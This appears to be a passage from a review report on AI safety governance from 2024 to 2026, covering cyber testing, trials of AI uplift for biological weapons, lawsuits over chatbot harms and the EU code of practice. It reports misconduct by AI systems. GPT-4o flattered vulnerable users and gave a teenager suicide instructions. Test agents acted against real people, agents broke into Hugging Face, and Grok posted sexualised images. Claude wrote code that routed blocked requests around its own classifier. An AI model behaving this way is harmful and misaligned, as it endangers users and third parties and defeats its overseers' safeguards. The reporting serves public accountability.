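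Governments get early warning of new AI abilities, and lately they have been most interested in hacking. An executive order of June 2, 2026 required American agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had finished the framework by early August. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not released the text in September, so outsiders could not tell what companies were being asked to do.

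These tests can themselves be dangerous. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside the test. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber work, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. The institute was able to resume most testing by October 1.

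British government testers depend on access that American companies and, in practice, the American government can withdraw. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the two companies to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. The companies launched the models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on September 22. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. In October the administration reversed its request, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

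The US centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By October the government had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of its senior officials. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding had passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre can still warn officials and help companies fix faults without publishing its results, but customers and journalists cannot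 use unpublished results to compare companies.

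## Trials of whether AI helps novices make biological weapons, 2024 to 2026

The AI companies with the strongest safeguards have concentrated them on biology. That effort is worthwhile only if a model without those safeguards would make a biological attack noticeably more likely. Researchers have studied part of this question by giving people a weapons-related task and comparing those who can use a model with those who have only the internet. Novices with a recent model answer more questions correctly and write better plans. In the largest laboratory trial, though, they finished the work no more often than novices without one.

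### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they have in mind, usually novices, and divide them into two groups, preferably at random. The control group can search the internet, and the other group can also use one or more AI models. This comparison matters because a model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds no danger. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, and ideally the graders do not know who used a model.

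Uplift is the difference between the groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies that people do better with a model, which the evidence does not always support.

Most trials are written exercises. Participants answer questions or write a plan, and specialists grade the result against a list of what a workable plan must contain. These trials take hours or days, and they can cover a real pathogen because nobody makes anything. But someone who writes a good plan can still ruin the experiment by contaminating a dish. In a laboratory trial, participants do the work with harmless materials, and researchers measure what they produce. Laboratory trials take months and cost far more, so there have been few.

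### Trials on paper

Two trials published in January 2024 found that language models helped little. The research organisation RAND asked 36 people, from novices to experts, to plan a biological attack, and those with a language model did about as well as those without. RAND's participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. OpenAI's trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, addressed this problem by using a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, too little to rule out chance.

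*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, which contributed to the company's decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. The paper also points out that earlier trials had as few as eight to ten participants, so one unusually good planner could change the result. In spring 2026, Anthropic tested trained biologists. Those using Claude Mythos Preview earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those using only the internet, but even the best plans from the Claude group were not fully workable.

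The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write step-by-step laboratory instructions, called a protocol, for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Those using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those using only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 4, and 4.7 times those odds is a success rate of 54%. The institute scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. It checked this scale by trying selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory.

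Zhang's team, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is also a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

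Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards barely hindered the participants, because 89.6% of those with models gave no sign of trouble getting past them. This is weak evidence about today's safeguards. Participants may have had trouble without showing it, and only 11% of them used Opus 4, the first Claude model that Anthropic released with its ASL-3 classifiers.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer trial in which 20 novices had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Some used Reflection's own model, Beam, and others used the Chinese model Kimi K3. The median score was zero in both groups. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could show only whether Beam would add to the danger from a model people could already get. OpenAI's framework rules out this kind of moving baseline by comparing models with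 the tools available in 2021.

### Trials in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, some with help from OpenAI's o1. Those who used o1 seemed to do slightly better, but ten people are too few to show whether the difference was real.

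*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The models ran without safety classifiers.

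The trial had five tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The main measure, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

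Models seemed to help with parts of the work. Of the participants who had them, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, but a fivefold gain is very unlikely.

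The main result is only partly reassuring because so few participants finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

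The table shows how closely the results follow the kind of task, and how old most of the tested models now are.

| Published | Models tested | Participants | Task | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Two public models | 36, from novices to experts | Plan an attack | No significant difference |
| January 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Answer questions about creating a threat | No significant difference |
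| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very few | Plan how to acquire a weapon | Notable improvement |
| December 2025 | Leading models up to October 2025 | Non-experts | Write a virus-recovery protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| December 2025 | o1 | 10 novices | Laboratory work with bacteria | No significant difference |
| February 2026 | Models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4 | 57 novices | Solve biology problems | Accuracy of just over 17%, against about 5% |
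| February 2026 | Models including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Opus 4, with GPT-5 for the last two weeks | 153 novices | Laboratory work modelling virus construction | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| November 2026 | Beam and Kimi K3 | 20 novices | Plan a virus reconstruction | No internet-only group |

### Why the results on paper and at the bench differ

The two February 2026 trials used many of the same models, so progress in AI cannot explain the gap between their results. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by practising or watching someone skilled. Participants in Hong's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models less useful, while those without access came to think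 they were missing out on more.

The models also gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues saw this most clearly in the DNA task, where models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants had to succeed at every stage to complete the core work, so growing cells quickly with a model's help did not improve their result on the main measure if the model's bad advice then made them fail a later stage.

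In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models for SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models' answers had frequently been wrong, and that 2026 models did better, for example by choosing the right DNA fragments and assembly method. The trial's result may therefore become less reassuring as models improve, because better models can avoid these errors even if they may not improve novices' manual skills. It will take another laboratory trial to show how many more novices would then succeed.

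Many participants used the models badly. In Zhang's trial, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. In Hong's trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the UK AI Security Institute found that heavier users did better in its own laboratory studies. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether more practice with chatbots would close the gap between what the models can do alone and what novices achieve with them.

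### The scientists Anthropic found

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. It knew of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a company. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation.

In the first case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request in May for help with a grant application. The application planned work at a military institute to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later changed the platform to send such requests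 to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

In the second case, a researcher planning work on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, which the classifiers did not cover, and got mostly clerical help. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. They also allowed most of the work on venoms and toxins in the last two cases. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were trained scientists studying new compounds with possible medical uses.

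Anthropic's classifiers clearly stopped a request in only one of the five cases, and its bans came after much of the other work, so headlines about the company blocking weapons research need qualifying. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Its head of threat intelligence told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, went further and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers", but the published details do not establish that. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

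Anthropic also had a commercial interest in appearing vigilant because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) noted. But it published some unflattering details, including how quickly banned users returned.

The cases show that trained researchers with their own laboratories go to some trouble to use American models for potentially dangerous work. The novice trials provide little evidence about such people, who already have the skills the novices lacked. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with even basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

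### What forecasters expect

In the survey described earlier, the median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models gained abilities such as expert troubleshooting in virology. If those risks stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% at the lower risk and 14% at the higher one.

Models were close to that ability by early 2025. METR (2026) recounts that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But o3 was one of the models in Hong's trial, where novices finished no more often with its help. A high score on such a test therefore poorly predicts what a novice can do in a laboratory with a model's help. A forecast that ties a fivefold increase in risk to that score is probably too high for novices, though it could still be right for trained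 people.

The forecasters predicted the trial itself poorly, which is another reason for caution. Specialists and superforecasters, people with a history of accurate predictions, expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet and 27% with AI models. They overestimated both figures, and the effect of the models most of all. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts, though some of that agreement may come from copying.

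### Does biology deserve its priority?

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs skill, equipment and materials, and must produce and spread the agent without getting caught. Although OpenAI has good reason to advertise what its models can do for scientists, its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. Hong's team gave participants a stocked laboratory and a harmless virus and split the work into separate tasks, but only about one in 17 completed the core of it. Few people want to kill at random, and none of Anthropic's five cases clearly involved someone who did.

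Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, answer that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They write for SecureBio, whose work assumes that the danger is serious, but the results from Hong's control group partly support them. Without any AI, five novices in that group completed the core tasks in eight weeks, and more than half of the group learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. If novices can learn these skills from the internet, the danger is greater than sceptics believe, but a chatbot's refusal to help does less to reduce it.

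Automation may also reduce the skill required. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still had to build it, stock it and fix some of its faults, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the work does not show novices could do anything dangerous with it.

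Another reply accepts that success is unlikely and is based on how many people could die. The gap between the specialists' two estimates amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year if every epidemic kills 100,000 people. A sceptic who thinks the specialists exaggerated a hundredfold would cut this to 12, which many everyday harms could exceed. But some epidemics would be much worse. If one in ten killed 10 million people and the rest still killed 100,000 each, the average toll would be about 1.1 million, and the expected loss would be about 130 deaths a year even after the hundredfold cut.

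The arithmetic is sound, but most of the total comes from the worst epidemics, for which there is the least evidence. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can also justify almost any precaution, so a company needs some evidence that the danger is real and that its safeguard reduces it. For biology, the trials on paper and the interest from trained scientists provide some evidence of the danger. The evidence that safeguards reduce it is weaker, since the operator in the chikungunya case switched to another model.

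The evidence still justifies a high priority for biology, because the possible loss is so large and Anthropic's classifiers add only a few percent to the cost of running its models. But it supports a different emphasis from that of the companies' first biological safeguards, which were meant mainly to stop people with little training, for whom the laboratory evidence of uplift is weakest. Trained researchers are more likely to be able to use a model's help, and a filter often cannot distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project by their questions alone. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from its five cases and now argues that companies should offer their most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

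## Lawsuits and scandals over harm to users, 2024 to 2026

Several people have died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, while no one is known to have died in a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help. The families of those who died have sued the companies, and attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, have since taken up these and other harms to users. Companies responded to some of this pressure within weeks, and there is little evidence that they did so by neglecting safeguards against weapons misuse.

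### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company introduced parental controls in March 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025).

OpenAI's troubles began that same month. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was getting emails from people who believed ChatGPT had revealed the mysteries of the universe to them. In April, the company tested several new versions of its default model, GPT-4o, on some users, who preferred one called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone warned that HH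 was too eager to flatter, but OpenAI released it on April 25. Users immediately mocked it for responses such as seeing potential in a "soggy cereal cafe", and within two days the company had decided to withdraw it.

OpenAI went back to the March version of ChatGPT, which was also sycophantic (it told people what they wanted to hear). Adam Raine, a California teenager, had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide since March. It sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical instructions. He died in April. Reporters eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

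So press attention shaped OpenAI's response even within this one problem. The company quickly dropped the version that had publicly embarrassed it but kept a similar one that was harming users out of public view. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

OpenAI also had no rule for holding back a flattering model, whereas its threshold for biological risk could hold back a dangerous one. The team that objected to HH could not block its release, and OpenAI had not finished a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI changed this in October 2025, when it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

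### What the companies built

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and its *Helping people when they need it most* added that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan on September 2, and the company released parental controls on September 29.

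OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how a parent can link their account to a teenager's, which automatically reduces sexual, violent and other sensitive content. The parent can also set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, or switch off features such as memory. If the system detects that a teenager may be considering self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case and alerts the parents if the danger looks acute. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) connects the announcement to the lawsuit. But OpenAI says it had begun building such tools earlier in the year, so the lawsuit may have sped up their release without being the reason OpenAI started work on them.

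The company also changed how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis. It began sending some sensitive conversations to slower reasoning models, which apply safety rules more consistently. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave other advice for an update to GPT-5 that October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the update cut unsatisfactory responses in real traffic by 65% to 80%, depending on the problem. On a deliberately difficult test about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 27% of answers from the August version of GPT-5 were satisfactory, compared with 92% from the updated version.

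OpenAI wrote the standard and did most of the measuring, and clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. But Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also found that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages. OpenAI was working on that weakness in May 2026, when it reported another large improvement in long conversations about suicide.

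Age prediction took longer. OpenAI outlined it in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) on September 16 and began the rollout on January 20, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from the account's age, the hours of activity, patterns of use and the user's stated age. Adults wrongly classed as minors can send a selfie to an identity-checking company. OpenAI was also preparing to allow adult content, according to a Reuters story in ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). This gave it a commercial reason to build age prediction, because it would need a way to keep children away from that content.

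The scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok was about harm to people who had never used it. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had Grok edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which it posted publicly. In January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which did little for the victims because subscribers could still make the images. Days later, as regulators in several countries opened investigations, X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

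States began regulating companion chatbots at about the same time. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also tell users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York had already passed a similar law, but it did not include a right to sue. OpenAI already had break reminders and parental controls when California's law took effect in January 2026, so the law's main effect on OpenAI was to make those protections harder to withdraw.

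### Weeks for parental controls, years for classifiers

| Company | Starting point | Safeguard | Time taken | Cost disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | Parental controls | About 5 months | None |
| OpenAI | The Raines' lawsuit, August 2025 | Parental controls | About 1 month | None |
| OpenAI | Its published plan, September 2025 | Age prediction | About 4 months | None |
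| xAI | Spread of sexualised images, around New Year 2026 | Limits on image editing | A few weeks | None |
| Anthropic | First weapons threshold, September 2023 | Biological classifiers on Claude Opus 4 | 20 months | Later, close to 5% of the cost of running some models |
| OpenAI | First weapons threshold, December 2023 | Biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent | 19 months | None |

On these figures, lawsuits and scandals got results several times faster than safety frameworks did. But the user protections came after people had been hurt, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their weapons thresholds before any model was close to them. Both companies also had safeguards ready when they first treated a model as having reached a threshold.

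OpenAI also had much earlier warnings of harm to users. In 2020 its staff noticed that people were growing dependent on Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance about eating disorders and suicide. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The main protections came about five years after those early warnings.

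Protections for teenagers also take less time to build than a biological classifier, which has to withstand experts who spend hundreds of hours trying to defeat it. OpenAI admits that someone who tries can get around its protections for teenagers, but such protections can still do a lot of good because a person in distress is usually not attacking the system.

None of these companies has said how much money, staff or computing power it devotes to protecting users. The clearest sacrifice is in OpenAI's usage figures. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" because the safer version was not connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality. It had accepted a commercial cost for user safety but began trying to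 recover it within about two months, while facing wrongful-death suits.

### Attorneys general and the FTC

On August 25, 2025, before OpenAI released its parental controls, 44 attorneys general warned 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) summarises seven more private suits filed that November, which allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

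Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* lists claims about self-harm and children's data, and describes chat logs connected to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. On June 12, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that they sought records on sycophancy, how OpenAI keeps users engaged and how it treats minors. OpenAI had filed to go public about a week earlier, which gave it another reason to resolve the matter. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations.

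Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of selling ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that its protections for young people lead the industry and that it will keep improving them.

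These suits came too late to have prompted ChatGPT for Teens, and the incidents they describe may all predate it. The states doubt that the current product is safer. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media found some of the new protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they worked.

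The states are using consumer protection law mainly on behalf of children, but they are also using it to make demands about catastrophic risk. Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Iowa's attorney general had already led 15 states in demanding answers about the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, California sued over that attack.

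The FTC's investigation covers a similar mixture of concerns. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that it began amid scrutiny of security incidents that companies had not disclosed. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) then revealed that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises Curi's account. No safeguard can yet be traced to these demands.

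In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over social media's effects on teenagers, close to the $20 billion bill Trout used to test whether an AI company could pay for a catastrophe. Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, protected social media companies for decades, but courts have rejected that defence for chatbots, according to TNW (2026). A company planning its safeguards in late 2026 has to treat harm to users as a possible multibillion-dollar liability, even if bad publicity alone would not have changed its plans.

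### Did work on weapons suffer?

A company that assigns engineers to suicide prevention has fewer left for preventing biological misuse, unless it hires more. It is hard to establish whether this has happened, because no company has published figures for staff or computing power moved between the two, and no public account of a reorganisation shows such a transfer. The employees' accounts in Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe many disagreements over user safety, but no employee is quoted as saying that user safety lost resources to work on weapons or took resources from it.

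The safeguards themselves are indirect evidence that user harms did not badly crowd out work on weapons, even at the companies where this should have been visible. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with its new biological protections in July 2025 and the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August, so it was working on both problems at once. In July 2026, after nearly a year of lawsuits, OpenAI's model still tied for first place in FAR.AI's ranking, and the company raised its prize for biological jailbreaks. The same ranking included the Grok version with better biological safeguards, about six months after the image scandal. The work could still have gone faster without the lawsuits.

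The employees' accounts suggest that user safety lost out mainly to growth. OpenAI released HH because users came back to it more often, and Turley's memo set a target for daily users. The states also accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. If OpenAI did break it, that left less for every kind of safety work, which gives people worried about pandemics or teenagers some shared interest.

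The two kinds of work can also share tools. In May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. It built them for suicide, self-harm and violence toward others. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says similar methods might later help with biology and cyber safety. That is plausible because someone planning an attack can spread innocent-looking questions over many chats. Sending difficult conversations to a slower reasoning model also resembles the two-stage monitor on ChatGPT agent.

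But each subject still needs its own rules and tests, and both projects need engineers to train the same model, computing power to run the checks, and users who will tolerate mistakes. The projects are most likely to compete over these shared needs, and companies disclose very little about any of this.

### Should harms to users come first?

Critics of the focus on catastrophe can point out that these harms have already happened to many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. It also estimated that 0.07%, or 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap.

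Most of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so the figures measure how many people it could help or hurt, not how many it injured. Even a tiny effect would matter at this scale. If, for illustration, bad answers led to one extra death for every 100,000 people who showed signs of suicidal intent in a given week, that would be 12 deaths a week, or about 620 a year. The biosecurity specialists' two estimates of epidemic risk differed by 1,200 expected deaths a year, across all models. Nobody knows the true rate for ChatGPT. Good answers may also save lives, which is another reason to spend money on them.

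Press coverage also helped uncover these harms, besides embarrassing OpenAI. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* notes that newspapers had covered the problem with growing insistence for a year before OpenAI published its estimates. Reporters were looking for psychological crises before the company searched its own conversations for them, so dismissing these harms as merely prominent in the press would ignore the reporters' part in finding them.

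An even better argument is that companies can measure what additional spending on user safety achieves. OpenAI can count bad answers about suicide before and after it changes a model, and its October update seems to have removed most of them, but nobody can count the epidemics that a biological classifier prevents. A company that wants to be sure its money does some good therefore has a reason to spend it on protecting users first, whichever danger is larger in total.

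One counterargument, based on the scale of catastrophes, is that the 1,200 figure leaves out the worst epidemics, and including them could raise it about tenfold. A company that always prioritized the most measurable harm would also never prepare for a disaster that has not happened yet.

This reply is stronger because nobody can withdraw a pathogen the way OpenAI withdrew HH within days. But the model OpenAI went back to kept flattering vulnerable people for months. A company can reverse only the harms it notices, and a suicide is as final for the person and their family as a death in an epidemic. Irreversibility is therefore a better reason to build biological safeguards in advance than to neglect people already using the product.

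Neither side's argument requires a company to choose between preventing catastrophic misuse and protecting its users. If the modest cost of Anthropic's classifiers and the speed of OpenAI's parental controls are at all typical, a large AI company can do both, and the harder choice is how much growth to give up for them.

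## The European code of practice on systemic risk, 2025 to 2026

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks. On July 10, 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that details one way to do this. Much of it resembled existing safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign.

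### Which companies it covers and what they gain by signing

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that deals with these models, along with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. They expected this part to apply to only 5 to 15 companies and gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models it would cover. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and they wanted the Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

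Signing gives a company legal certainty that non-signatories lack, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

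According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect for new models on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

### From the list of risks to the model report

A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. Before each release, it must identify the model's systemic risks and must always consider four: that the model could enable a CBRN attack or accident, that it could enable a large and sophisticated cyberattack, that people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut it down, and that someone could use it for harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people do or believe by targeting large populations or high-stakes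 decision-makers.

The company must also draw up a list of other risks from five broad types: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

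For every risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, called tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. These tiers are much the same as the capability thresholds in company frameworks.

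The company sets its own tiers, but it must justify them and add a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model and for safeguards that someone circumvents or switches off. Anthropic's biological classifiers, for example, were off for its contractors for eleven months.

If a risk is not acceptable, the company must not go ahead. It has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The safeguards must be robust enough against jailbreaks and further training intended to remove them, given how the company distributes the model. The company can choose among safeguards such as classifiers, refusal training, filtered training data and restricted access.

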